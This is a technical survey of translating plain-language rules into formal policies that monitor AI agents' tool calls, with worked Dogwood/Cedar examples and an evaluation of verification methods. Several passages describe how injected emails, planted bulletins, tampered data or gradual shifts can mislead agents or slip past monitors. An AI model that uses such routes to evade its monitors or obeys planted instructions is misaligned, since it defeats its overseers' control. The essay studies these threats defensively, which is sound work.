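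Other restrictions come from the prototype. It traces programs with `strace`, a standard Linux tool that slows them considerably. The team suggests replacing it with a faster tracer built into the kernel. Tracing stops when the foreground command ends. Isolate pauses any process still running at that point, and the policy can forbid such processes. Tether blocks access to kernel interfaces that can move data without the calls it records. This may break legitimate programs that use those interfaces.

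In the experiments, the proxy could decrypt HTTPS only for the imitation services. For real websites, Tether would need a proxy that terminates encrypted connections, like OpenShell's, which would require the same additions to the trusted computing base.

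## Translating written rules into formal policy

The monitors described so far enforce rules that somebody has already written in a formal language, but the employee wrote two English sentences. A person can translate those two, though a company's handbooks may contain far more rules than anyone wants to translate by hand, so several teams now use a language model to draft the formal policy. Amazon made its translator for Cedar generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), and has since extended it to Dogwood.

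### Splitting the instruction and grounding its words

The first step is to split the text into separate requirements. The service in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* breaks a document into atomic rules, each about a particular tool or set of tools. The employee's instruction contains five:

1. The agent may email Alice.
2. It may email nobody else.
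3. The text must be the public part of the sales report.
4. The agent may send at most one email.
5. Nothing confidential may leave the company by any route.

The instruction is also an order to send the email. A policy can permit the email but can't send it, so the order stays in the agent's task.

The next step is grounding, which ties each word to something the monitor can check. AWS's service works from a schema that lists each tool's name, arguments and return values, which it generates from the agent's MCP tool list. Suppose the schema includes a mail tool and a report tool that returns a report's public fields as text:

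| Words | What the monitor can check | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| (No agent named) | The caller's identity | Which agents the rules cover |
| "Email" | A call to `send_email` | Whether calendar invitations and shared links also count |
| "Alice" | The `to` argument | Which Alice, and which of her addresses |
| "the public part of the sales report" | The text that `get_public_summary` returned for one report | Which report, and whether the tool omits every confidential field |
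| "once" | A count of earlier events | Whether failed attempts count, and when the count restarts |
| "confidential" | Nothing directly, since Dogwood puts no labels on data | Whether requirement 3 is an acceptable substitute |
| "leaves the company" | Calls to tools that can send data out | Which tools those are, and whether Alice is inside the company |

The first row is easy to overlook. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises stating who may act, what they may do and under what conditions. It gives "Allow processing refunds under $500" as an incomplete rule because it doesn't say who may process them. The one-email limit and the `forbid` on other recipients must both name the agent they cover.

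For "once", AWS advises policy writers to specify whether they mean attempts or completed actions. AWS's pages differ on whether a denied call counts as an attempt. The authoring post counts it, whereas the documentation says that the gateway records it as an `error`. If the post is right, an agent whose email to a stranger was denied would have used up its one email to Alice. An operator should test this before relying on the rule.

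### The rules in Dogwood

With those decisions made, the translator can draft the policy. Here is one version, with short names in place of full identifiers:

```
// A. The agent may fetch the public summary of this report.
permit (
    principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"report-agent",
    action == AgentCore::Action::"ReportTarget___get_public_summary",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"office-gateway"
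)
when { context.input.report_id == "sales-q3" };

// B. It may email Alice exactly the text that the tool returned.
permit (
    principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"report-agent",
    action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___send_email",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"office-gateway"
)
when {
    context.input.to == "alice@example.com" &&
    context.input.subject == "Sales report" &&
    !(context.input has bcc)
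}
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h
        AgentCore::Action::"ReportTarget___get_public_summary"::response{
            eventResource: resource,
            input.report_id: "sales-q3",
            output.text: context.input.body
        }
};

// C. It may not send a second email.
forbid (
    principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"report-agent",
    action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___send_email",
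    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"office-gateway"
)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long). (
        (count for (t: Timepoint). where (
            formerly within 24h (
                AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___send_email"::request{
                    eventResource: resource } && tp(t)
            )
        )) == n && n > 1
    )
};
```

The employee never mentioned anything like policy A, but the other policies depend on it. Without it, the gateway would refuse the call to the report tool. AWS warns that a denied action never produces a `response`, so policy B would never permit the email because the event it requires would be missing.

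Policy B requires the email's body to match the tool's output character for character. This keeps the confidential prices out, but it also stops the agent from adding "Dear Alice". The policy fixes the subject line too, because otherwise the agent could put a price there.

Requirements 2 and 5 have no policy of their own. Default deny covers them unless someone later adds a broader `permit`. One of AWS's translations has the same weakness. Its example bank prohibits transfers unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for that account in the past 15 minutes, and the translator turned this into a `permit` with verification as a condition. If another sentence in the bank's document produced a second `permit` for transfers, the gateway would allow them without verification. The translator used the safer form, a `forbid` with an `unless` clause, for a rule requiring a supervisor's approval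 for refunds over $500.

### Checking the draft and refusing what cannot be expressed

AWS's service then runs Dogwood's command-line tools on each draft. If the model had written `context.input.recipient` in policy B, the compiler would reject it because the mail tool has no such argument. The service returns any error to the model, which retries a limited number of times. But the compiler would accept the wrong Alice's address, or `n > 2` in policy C, since both are valid Dogwood. AWS states that validation does not confirm that a policy matches its author's intention.

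The service also uses automated reasoning tools to check safety conditions for plain Cedar rules. These tools don't work on temporal conditions, so policies B and C would get a weaker check than policy A.

Some requirements should never reach the drafting step. AWS's service sets these aside first, because a forced translation could pass validation and enforce the wrong thing. AWS gives four reasons for refusing a rule:

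- **It isn't about an action.** An agent should always act in the customer's best financial interest.
- **It asks for a change instead of a verdict.** The system should remove a Social Security number from a note before storing it. A policy engine can only allow or deny the call.
- **The language can't express it.** The bank prohibits wire transfers at weekends and on federal holidays, but Dogwood has no function for the day of the week and no holiday calendar.
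- **It goes beyond what the monitor observes.** A customer may make ten transfers a day across all sessions, but each session has a separate history.

"Nothing confidential leaves the company" also belongs on the list of refusals, at least as the employee phrased it. Dogwood rules can call a content classifier, and the translator sets its confidence threshold to 0.2 if the document doesn't give one. AWS uses such a classifier to block dispute filings that contain a Social Security number, but a confidential price has no distinctive format to look for. The employee can accept policy B instead or use a monitor that tracks labels.

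The service returns two lists: the valid policies, each with the sentence it came from, and the rules it set aside. Somebody has to read the second list as well. If the translator sets aside a permission, the agent can't do part of its job and somebody will probably notice. If it sets aside a prohibition, the prohibited action will go ahead whenever another policy permits it.

Generated policies are drafts that must be installed in a separate step. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service deletes these drafts after seven days unless somebody creates policies from them. The creation request can be set to fail if validation finds any problem. An administrator can first run a temporal policy in a log-only mode, which records its verdicts without enforcing them. The agent should not hold a credential that can create policies, since it could then install its own drafts.

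### How often translation goes wrong

AWS's post gives worked examples but no error rates. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tested a similar translator on rules for agents that handle medical records. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements. Their system works as follows:

1. A program derives a Cedar schema from the tool definitions.
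2. Gemini 3 Pro drafts policies from the schema, the agent's instructions and the written rules.
3. Cedar's tools check syntax and types, and look for conflicts and for policies that have no effect. The model gets up to three retries.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the policies match the original text, and its criticisms go back to the drafting model.

The written rules came from Hong and colleagues, who had produced 88 of them for MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-record tasks, and written guards by hand for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their Cedar policies. Among runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, the policies blocked 253 of 259 on ordinary tasks and all 99 on adversarial ones.

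Mondl and colleagues interpret these rates as evidence that the translation covers more of the written policy than the handwritten guards do. However, a policy that refused every write would have scored even higher. The study measured coverage but did not test whether the agents could still do their work, and it gives no false-positive rate. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both require the user to confirm a write beforehand. The recorded runs probably contain few such confirmations, much as the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals.

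The paper doesn't state how many of the 88 rules the translation covers, and the published policies don't show it either. They contain 39 prohibitions, of which 19 cite the written rules as their source. The other 20 cite the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server, which Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed into Cedar to make the comparison fair. Four of the written policy's eight sections produced no Cedar rules because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself. The policy set also starts with a policy that permits everything, so any action the translation overlooked stays allowed.

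Two of the prohibitions conflict in practice. A rule from the server's code refuses any service order not marked "stat" (the hospital term for "immediately"), while a rule from the written policy refuses "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. Together they refuse every routine order. Each rule is valid Cedar, and some orders still satisfy both, so a search for logical contradictions would not flag the conflict.

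Many of the Cedar rules are short because other code interprets the messages. For example, one rule requires the user to confirm a review of the patient's allergies before the agent prescribes a drug. Cedar checks a single true-or-false field, which a separate program sets by searching the user's messages for patterns with words such as "checked" or "none". If that program wrongly sets the field to true, the rule will permit the prescription even if the Cedar translation is faithful.

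*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the translator more tightly and does report false positives. It enforces the written rules that come with agent skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions, scripts and tools. VIGIL turns the agent's run into a list of events and extracts every action, argument name and value that occurred. Claude Opus 4.6 then translates the written rules using only that vocabulary, and must return "Unsupported" if it can't express a rule that way. Ordinary code rejects any translated statement that uses an unknown name, and an SMT solver checks the rest against the events.

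VIGIL's policy language has six standard forms, including "A never happens", "A happens only after B" and "after A, C must not happen until B". A rule can use a shared variable to require that two events involve the same object, so that an agent may, for example, use a file only after validating that same file. These features help the translator avoid reducing every rule to a ban on a single action.

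The team tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, which they labelled by hand as 72 violations and 80 benign runs:

| System | Violations detected | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 (95.8%) | 8 (10.0%) |
| VIGIL without the structured policy form | 65 (90.3%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| VIGIL without grounded arguments | 46 (63.9%) | 13 (16.2%) |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 (66.7%) | 5 (6.3%) |
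| Progent | 40 (55.6%) | 47 (58.8%) |
| AgentSpec | 34 (47.2%) | 12 (15.0%) |

Grounding the arguments made the largest difference. Without it, a rule can refer to file deletion in general but not to deleting a particular file. The comparison with Progent and AgentSpec is less informative because Li and colleagues wrote approximate rules for both. Many of the violations also depend on earlier events that neither system normally tracks. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the language-model judge performed about as well as VIGIL.

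These figures measure the whole system, but the paper traces some errors to the translator. In one case, a rule restricted bulk calendar changes. The translator dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. The faulty translation used only permitted names, so the name check accepted it. VIGIL's missed violations come instead from actions inside opaque scripts, which never appear in its list of events.

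The error rates also apply only to fairly clear rules, because the team discarded runs in which the written rule was ambiguous or the recording lacked the evidence to tell whether the agent had followed it. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the team confirmed 34 of them.

### Translating once or for every task

A company can translate its rules once, when it deploys the agent, and have people review the result. An error then affects every task until somebody finds it, but the reviewers have only one policy to study. A policy written at deployment has to be broad, because nobody knows yet what each employee will ask for. It could limit the agent's emails to the company's customers, for example, but not to the one person a particular task involves.

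The alternative is to write a new policy for each task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that general-purpose agents need this because whether an action is appropriate depends on the purpose of the task. For example, an agent may be right to delete emails when the user wants to clear out junk, but not when the user wants a summary. Their system, Conseca, gives a language model the user's request, the tools' documentation and some trusted context. For each tool, the model outputs whether the agent may use it, text patterns that restrict its arguments, and an explanation that lets a user or an expert review the policy. Ordinary code then checks every call against the patterns.

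If the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, Conseca might permit replies only to company addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject, and forbid deleting anything.

Conseca enforces whatever the policy writer produces, so the policy writer is given only trusted context. If it read the inbox, an attacker's email could cause it to permit forwarding confidential messages, and the enforcement code would follow that policy and allow the attack. The agent itself may read the attacker's email because the policy is fixed by then. Progent protects its first policy mostly in the same way.

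The developer decides which context to trust. In the prototype, the trusted context includes email addresses, the user's email categories, file and folder names, and the date. More context allows a tighter policy. With a list of addresses, for example, the model can restrict emails to one team instead of the whole company. But Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an address could contain hidden instructions. File names could too, if an attacker can get an attachment saved under a name they chose.

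The restriction also prevents the model from writing a good policy for a task whose details are in untrusted text, such as "do what my manager's email asks". In the employee's case, the model could name Alice's address in the policy if the company directory were trusted. If her address appeared only in an incoming email, the model would have to permit a wider range of addresses or leave the agent unable to send the summary.

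Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 file and email tasks, five times each. Without a policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. It completed 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages to another address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded messages even when the user had asked it only to sort emails. Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails said. The test was small and artificial and used only one planted email, so the result illustrates the idea but does not measure how reliable the policies are.

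Checking a new policy for every task takes time, and small errors are easy to miss. The sender pattern in Conseca's published example accepts any name containing "alice", including "malice". A recipient pattern with the same flaw could match `alice@example.com.attacker.net`. Conseca can ask the user to approve each policy, but a user with many tasks may stop reading them. Google has nevertheless adopted the design in Gemini Enterprise to check agents' proposed tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

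VIGIL also translates its rules for each run, which takes about four seconds. Its translator receives more input than Conseca's, including samples of text from the agent's run, some of which an attacker may have written. Rules must use known names, which limits what an injected instruction could achieve, but the translator could still write a weak rule with those names. None of the published tests includes this attack. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated policy for each skill to save time. If the stored policy came from a clean run, this would also keep later attackers' text out of the translator's prompt.

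AgentCore is better suited to translating rules once than to translating them for each task. The employee's rules include two temporal policies, and an engine can hold 25 temporal policies, so each engine could serve at most 12 such tasks at a time. Adding a temporal policy would also invalidate the sessions open on that engine.

### Whether the translator has to be trusted

Conseca includes the policy generator among its trusted components. This is necessary because nothing between the generator and the enforcement code checks whether the policy is right. A model outside the enforcement path can still decide what the monitor will allow, so an exact check on every call doesn't remove the model from the trusted computing base.

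A reliable check before installation can remove it. Isabelle did this for the proofs that Claude Code helped write for Dongol. But a translator writes the specification itself, and people still have to judge whether a specification is what somebody meant. The existing checks therefore remove the translator from the trusted set only for the properties they establish:

| System | Checks before the policy takes effect | What remains trusted for the policy's meaning |
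|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Syntax and names; safety conditions for plain Cedar; a separate request to create the policy | Whoever reviews and creates the policy |
| Mondl and colleagues | Syntax, types and conflicts; a second language model | Both models, unless a person reviews the result |
| VIGIL | Names and form of each statement | The translator |
| Conseca | Optional approval by the user | The translator, or the user who approves |

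A second model may catch some of the first one's mistakes, but relying on it adds another model to the trusted set. A person can be trusted in place of the models if they can read the formal language and have time to do so. An administrator who installs every AgentCore draft without reading it is still trusting the translator, even if the procedure requires review.

The company can limit this trust by using both kinds of translation. Suppose a reviewed policy lets agents send customers only text from the public-summary tool. A model then writes a second policy for the employee's task, and the monitor allows an action only if both policies permit it, as Agenra does with its two lists of permissions. A mistake in the second policy could let the agent send the summary to the wrong customer, but not release the price table. The company therefore has to trust the model with the employee's choice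 of recipient but not with the confidentiality rule, which still depends on a reliable review of the company's own policy.

AWS returns each policy next to the sentence it came from, so reviewers would fairly easily notice a dropped word such as "bulk". This layout would not show them the weakness in the bank's transfer rule, which works correctly by itself and fails only when another policy also permits transfers.

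## Checking that the formal policy says what was meant

A reviewer who compares each rule with a single sentence of the written source can miss faults that appear only when several rules interact. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a stricter standard for the whole policy, called mutual entailment, under which the written source and the formal policy should allow the same actions in every state the deployment can reach.

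Let N(s, a) be the verdict of the written source on action a in state s, and P(s, a) the verdict of the policy. The policy is right if

N(s, a) = P(s, a) for every reachable state s and every action a.

The formula includes the state because rules such as "once" depend on earlier calls. A policy can be wrong by allowing something the source forbids, which leaves a security gap, or by refusing something the source allows, which stops the agent from doing its job.

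Nobody can check this equation directly, because only P has exact values. The employee never specified whether a bounced email counts, so N has no definite value after a bounce. A language model could estimate N, but then the check would be probabilistic too. The paper therefore proposes three ways to relax the standard and describes each as an open research problem.

One is grounding. Agreement is well defined only for a fixed list of terms with fixed meanings. The list must cover the agent's possible actions and any concept the source uses but doesn't define, such as "confidential". The company would first settle what counts as confidential and then check whether the policy agrees with the employee's sentences under that meaning.

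Even when the terms are fixed, checking that a formal rule matches the English remains probabilistic. Restricting the form of the English, the policy or both might make the check reliable enough to be worth combining with exact enforcement. VIGIL's six standard rule forms are one such restriction.

Last, a translator should come with a limit on how far its policy can still depart from the source, and it should be able to refine the policy as the task changes. A benchmark error rate is not such a limit, because it doesn't restrict how wrong the next policy can be.

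### Coverage and faithfulness

Palumbo and colleagues apply two checks to a translated policy before FORGE enforces it. The coverage check tests whether every relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule, which catches prohibitions the translator left out. The faithfulness check tests whether the text justifies every rule, which catches permissions the translator added. When either check fails, the translator may have made a mistake or the source may be ambiguous. Either way, somebody has to revise the policy.

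Back-translation can automate the faithfulness check. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translate written rules into a policy graph, using a format from NIST, the US standards agency. A language model fills in a fixed template for each sentence, and an ordinary compiler builds the graph. The system then writes each rule back as an English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the source sentence states that rule. A person reviews any rule that the check flags.

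The team tested this on 714 sentences from four public datasets. The translation was wrong for 31 of them, and the check found 26 of those. It sent about 75 sentences (10.5%) to review, so roughly one in three flagged sentences had been mistranslated.

Checks on a policy's form do much worse. The team's earlier system tested, for example, whether every sentence appeared in the graph and whether any rule both allowed and denied the same access. These tests caught 9.2% of the errors the team inserted to give users too much access, such as access to a patient's whole record instead of only the medical identifier.

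Back-translation starts from the rules, so it cannot by itself find a requirement that has no rule. It is also useful only if people read the same rule that the monitor enforces. In Habib and colleagues' graph, a permission can carry a condition, such as "before registration closes". The input language of NIST's policy engine cannot express conditions, so the standard export keeps them only as comments. A reviewer could approve a rule with a deadline while the engine enforces it without one. The team also tested a stricter export that omits conditional permissions, so the engine denies those requests.

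### Comparing policies with a solver

An SMT solver can analyse all possible requests at once, without a list of test cases. According to Palumbo and colleagues, analysis before deployment can find contradictions, rules made redundant by more general ones, and the conditions that would make a policy block a sensitive action. These analyses are not always complete for fully recursive policies.

Questions about particular actions can expose faults that a search for contradictions misses. In the medical policy that Mondl and colleagues generated, two valid rules together refuse every routine order. An engineer could ask the solver for any routine order that the policy permits, and it would find none, but the engineer would first have to think of that question.

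The comparison used to check whether a revision narrows a policy can also check a translation. If the translated policy allows a request that a second policy refuses, the solver returns that request. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives an example of a small error this can reveal. A model asked to let developers read project files might grant access to `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`. The solver could return a request for `project-payroll`, which only the looser pattern covers. The paper also calls for readable summaries of how two policies differ, since a single request illustrates only one difference.

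This comparison requires a second policy that somebody has reason to trust. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, build one from small pieces. Their system proposes one condition at a time and displays it in plain English next to its source sentence, and a reviewer approves or rejects it. The reviewer can be a person or another model. From the approved conditions, ordinary code calculates a floor F, the requests the final policy must allow, and a ceiling C, the most it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and the solver checks that

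F ⊆ A(P) ⊆ C,

where A(P) is the set of requests that the policy P allows. If the check fails, the counterexample goes back to the model, which repairs the policy while F and C stay fixed.

AutoCedar also prompts the reviewer about things the document leaves out. If the document lists permitted cases without saying whether the list is complete, the reviewer has to decide whether it is. In the employee's case, the reviewer would decide whether the summary to Alice is the only email the agent may send.

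The floor and ceiling cover only actions that the document allows or restricts. If the employee's instructions mention email but not calendar invitations, no check would reject a rule that permits invitations. The checks can also miss a misreading of the vocabulary. In the paper's example, band members may download their band's album. If the schema gives each user only a role, such as "band member", members of any band can download it. Every later check uses the same schema, so the reviewer has to catch this error in the schema.

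### Proving an invariant or finding a counterexample

A solver that compares individual requests can't check a rule about sequences, such as one that allows an action only once. Engineers can instead state an invariant, a property that must hold after every permitted sequence of actions, and then try to prove it or find a sequence that breaks it.

In Tether, the monitor for shell commands, an invariant takes only a few lines. This one requires that secret data never enter the agent's context:

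```
security_check noSecretAccess: Label where
  assume: Taint.C ⊑ Sensitive
  bad: ¬(Taint.C ⊑ Sensitive)
```

`Taint.C` is the confidentiality label on everything the agent has read. The `assume` line restricts the starting states, and the `bad` line describes the state the agent must never reach. Sistla and colleagues can also start from one fixed assignment of labels, but that version is weaker because the proof may no longer apply after the company relabels a file. If the invariant is false, the search still may not find a sequence that breaks it, because the search budget is limited.

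A policy that refuses every action satisfies any prohibition, so a check must also test whether the policy allows useful actions. Shivakumar and colleagues search Agenra's policies for both forbidden sends and useful deliveries. If they find neither, they report the result as vacuous instead of safe. AutoCedar's floor has a similar purpose.

Shivakumar and colleagues also made 67 systematic changes to policies to find out what their analysis would detect. The parser rejected only seven of the changed policies. Of the rest, five allowed something forbidden, 22 blocked legitimate uses, two did both, and 31 produced the same verdicts as before. Some of those 31 changes may be harmless, while others may matter only in cases the analysis didn't cover.

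### Replaying recorded runs

Engineers can also run a policy on recorded calls that agents proposed and look for wrong verdicts. This tests the policy on realistic behaviour, but it can't show which of two rules is right if they differ only on calls that aren't in the recordings.

In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), researchers had a language model propose access rules from a log of past requests. In one run, it recovered eight of the nine true rules exactly. In place of the ninth, it proposed a more general rule that covered the same 54 permitted requests, and no one could have told from the log that this rule was too broad. When tested on held-out requests, the general rule granted one that the true rule would have denied.

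### One faulty translation, check by check

Suppose a translator turns "the public part of the sales report" into a rule that the email's text must carry a public label. Agenra's original policy for the report task had this fault. Its rule about the text was:

```
flow allow publish { to: sink carrying: { sensitivity: == Public } }
```

The policy correctly refuses the price table, any recipient other than Alice and a second email. But it lets the agent send Alice any other text labelled public, which in this policy includes content from untrusted outside sources. An attacker could write a message with false bank details and get the agent to send it to Alice in the company's name. The policy lacks this rule:

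```
origin report_body { via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize }
```

`Sanitize` is the tool that extracts the report's public fields, and the rule requires the email's text to come from it. Whether a check finds the omission depends on what it compares the policy with:

| Check | Result for the faulty policy |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Passes, because the requirement about the text has a rule |
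| Faithfulness | Fails if the rule reads "the agent may send Alice any public text", but probably passes if it reads "the text must be public" |
| Search for contradictions or unused rules | Passes, because the rules are consistent and all of them can apply |
| Comparison with a second policy | Finds the fault if the second policy restricts where the text comes from |
| Invariant: "no confidential text goes out" | Holds, so a proof succeeds |
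| Invariant: "the text of every email comes from `Sanitize`" | Fails, with a counterexample in which the agent sends Alice another public document |
| Replay | Finds the fault if the recordings contain such an email and somebody knows that the policy should refuse it |

The faithfulness check works better when the English version of a rule states what the rule permits. A reviewer is more likely to object to a rule described as permitting "any public text" than to one described by a restriction that is true but incomplete.

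In Shivakumar and colleagues' live trials, no attack exploited the fault. The replay that exposed it used the handwritten guard as the second policy, because the recordings alone did not show which verdict was right. When the team removed the origin rule from the corrected policy, Agenra's search also found a forbidden send, which the team reproduced on the actual tools.

### Whether an invariant is easier to judge than a policy

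An invariant is also a translation of what somebody meant, so it can contain the same mistakes as the policy. In Agenra's report task, the corrected policy still did not limit what goes into `Sanitize`, and Agenra's search missed this gap because the team's definition of a forbidden send had the same omission.

Sistla and colleagues argue that checking a policy can be simpler than writing one. Tether's policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, while the team states its goals as seven invariants. A reader can judge the three-line example above without knowing how the 24 rules interact. If an engineer adds an exception that lets secret data into the agent's context, the invariant can't be proved. The same invariants can be reused for every later version of the policy, so reviewers don't have to start over when the rules change.

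The argument is convincing for slips in a long policy, but weaker for misunderstandings and omissions. A short invariant still depends on definitions elsewhere. If somebody mistakenly labels the price table as public, the prices will go out even if Tether proves that no secret data leaves. A reader may also agree with each of seven invariants and not notice that an eighth is missing.

An invariant therefore protects better when someone other than the policy's author writes it from the original text. A fault then goes undetected only if both people make compatible mistakes. If one language model drafts both the policy and the invariants from the same misreading, a proof that they agree is little evidence that either is right.

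### How often people and models get policies wrong

Recent systems almost always produce policies that are formally valid. *Reparo* (2026) has language models write policies from the contents of software repositories and repair them using a validator's error messages. After repair, 99–100% were valid. Studies that check whether the policies are also right find more errors:

| Study and method | What was measured | Correct |
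|---|---|---|
| Vatsa and colleagues, Cedar written directly | Whole policies | 66.0% |
| Vatsa and colleagues, AutoCedar | Whole policies | 89.0% |
| Habib and colleagues, NIST's graph format | Sentences translated | 95.7% |

The last figure is not comparable with the other two, because Vatsa and colleagues count a policy as wrong if any of its decisions is wrong, while Habib and colleagues score each sentence separately.

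The choice of reference also affects the measured accuracy. Habib and colleagues scored their system by exact match with one annotator's rules. It matched on only 30–64% of sentences, depending on the dataset, but many of the mismatches were equally good ways to write the same rule. Vatsa and colleagues avoid this problem by using a solver to check whether two policies allow the same requests.

AutoCedar's results also suggest that most of its remaining errors come from requests its schema can't express. The schema could not express 46 of 316 requests drawn from documents in healthcare, education and conference management, but the policies decided all but two of the other 270 correctly. When the same model wrote the policies directly, it could express 253 of the requests but decided only 109 correctly.

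Missing conditions are especially dangerous because a rule without one usually permits more. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined 77 policies that a model wrote directly in Rego, a general-purpose policy language. All of them compiled, but only three of eight prohibitions were complete. The model left out the ownership condition in three of the five policies that needed one, and a condition on a record's status in four of nine. These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but they show that policies that compile can still lack important restrictions.

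There is much less evidence on how often human reviewers approve a wrong rule. In a study by Habib and colleagues, two people independently classified the study's sentences by type of rule and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reviewers may well disagree more often about whether a rule has exactly the right conditions, because that is harder to judge than its type. Some rules may also never be reviewed. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of developers said they always verify AI-generated code before release.

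Experience with SELinux, a part of Linux that confines programs according to a system-wide policy, suggests that a policy may need a lot of correction after its first draft. Sistla and colleagues say that the security community took around five years to develop practical SELinux policies, though they cite no source for the figure. They describe the usual process as drafting a policy, testing it on harmless and hostile behaviour, and refining it. A company can do the same with a policy that it keeps for years, but a policy that a model writes for a single task has to be right in its first version because there is no such period for correcting it.

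## Rules that need judgement

Redrafting or better review can't fix a rule whose key word has no formal definition. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context and can't be expressed in formal policy languages. Rules of this kind are common. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of written instructions for Claude Code, with the product's built-in permission controls. An automated classifier matched 16.6% of the rules to a control, and human annotators' labels suggest that only about a third of those matches were right. "Never commit secrets" has no matching control, because permission patterns don't inspect content.

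The Dogwood policy lets the agent send Alice only the exact text of the public summary. The employee runs into the same problem when they want the agent to add a short personal note that "gives away nothing confidential". No tool returns the note, so the monitor has no original to compare it with. The operator can replace "confidential" with a test, have a classifier estimate whether the note gives away anything confidential, or ask a model or a person to decide.

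### Replacing the word with a test

For the note, the operator could forbid digits and any name on the customer list. The monitor can check both exactly, and this adds only the list and a little code to the trusted set. But the test doesn't match the word's meaning, so the monitor would refuse "See you on the 14th" and allow "Our biggest client gets a third off".

A test works better when the rule concerns something that behaves regularly, such as a machine wearing out. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that schedule industrial maintenance. The agent receives an estimate of how many operating cycles a machine has left, consults manuals and issues work orders. If somebody tampers with the sensor data, the estimate may wrongly show that a healthy engine has three cycles left, and the agent may order an overhaul. The agent is allowed to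 use the tool and the number comes from the usual source, so rules about tools and data sources don't block the order.

ConfGuard checks whether an estimate is reasonable using the physical fact that remaining life never rises and that it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The monitor subtracts from each recently accepted estimate the cycles that have passed since, then compares the median of the results with the new estimate. If the gap exceeds a threshold, a human decides. For example, if the monitor accepted an estimate of 80 cycles ten cycles ago, the new one should be near 70. An estimate of 20 has fallen too fast, and one of 110 has risen.

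ConfGuard also checks the agent's decision. It puts a margin around the estimate, based on past errors, and uses the resulting range to set the urgency. In the paper's jet-engine tests, a range entirely below 25 cycles calls for immediate maintenance, one entirely above 60 calls for no action, and any other range calls for an inspection. In one example, a planted service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate maintenance while it truthfully reports 70 cycles. The range is 42.1 to 97.9, which calls for an inspection, so ConfGuard rejects the order. A check on the reported number alone would have let the order through because the number was accurate.

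The operator chooses a target false-alarm rate, and ConfGuard sets its threshold from complete records of machines that were not attacked. With a target of 5%, it escalated 2.7% of 10,196 clean readings from simulated jet engines. The target holds on average if there are at least 19 such records and they resemble those of the machines in service.

An attacker who knows the thresholds could cause a needless overhaul on 52.9% of healthy-engine readings when the monitor only checked for a plausible range, and on 4.6% with ConfGuard. But an attacker who shifts the estimate slightly at each step also shifts the history that ConfGuard compares it with, and this worked on 63.8% of healthy readings in the team's test. ConfGuard also doesn't check other fields, such as part numbers.

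This treatment adds the estimator, the calibration records, the physical limits and the urgency rule to the trusted set. A poor estimator weakens detection without raising the expected rate of false alarms. The test must also capture the meaning of the original word. Whether it does is a question of physics for engine wear, but nobody has a comparable law for what counts as confidential.

### Putting a classifier's estimate into a formal rule

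A classifier can estimate the probability that the agent's note contains something confidential. A formal rule can then compare that probability with a threshold, as rules from AWS's translator do. But risks add up across messages, and applying the threshold to each message separately doesn't account for this. If one message has a 45% chance of containing a secret and another has a 25% chance, a 50% threshold allows both, although the chance that at least one contains a secret may be as high as 70%.

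Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, carry the probabilities through the whole run and apply one threshold at the end. In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside vendor. A classifier gives A a 90% chance of being sensitive and B a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The merged file is sensitive if B is, or if A is and the redaction fails:

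| Event | If the errors are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A is sensitive and the redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.10 |
| The merged file is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30 |

The risk is highest, at 30%, if the redaction fails only when A is sensitive and B is not. A monitor that blocks at 30% would stop the email in that case but send it at any lower figure. If the redaction fails only when A contains nothing sensitive, the risk is just B's 20%. Given only the three probabilities, the true risk could be anywhere from 20% to 30%.

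Assuming independence causes an even larger error when the agent runs the same redaction tool twice. If one run has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both runs fail is still 10%, because a tool that overlooks a customer's name the first time will overlook it again. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 1%.

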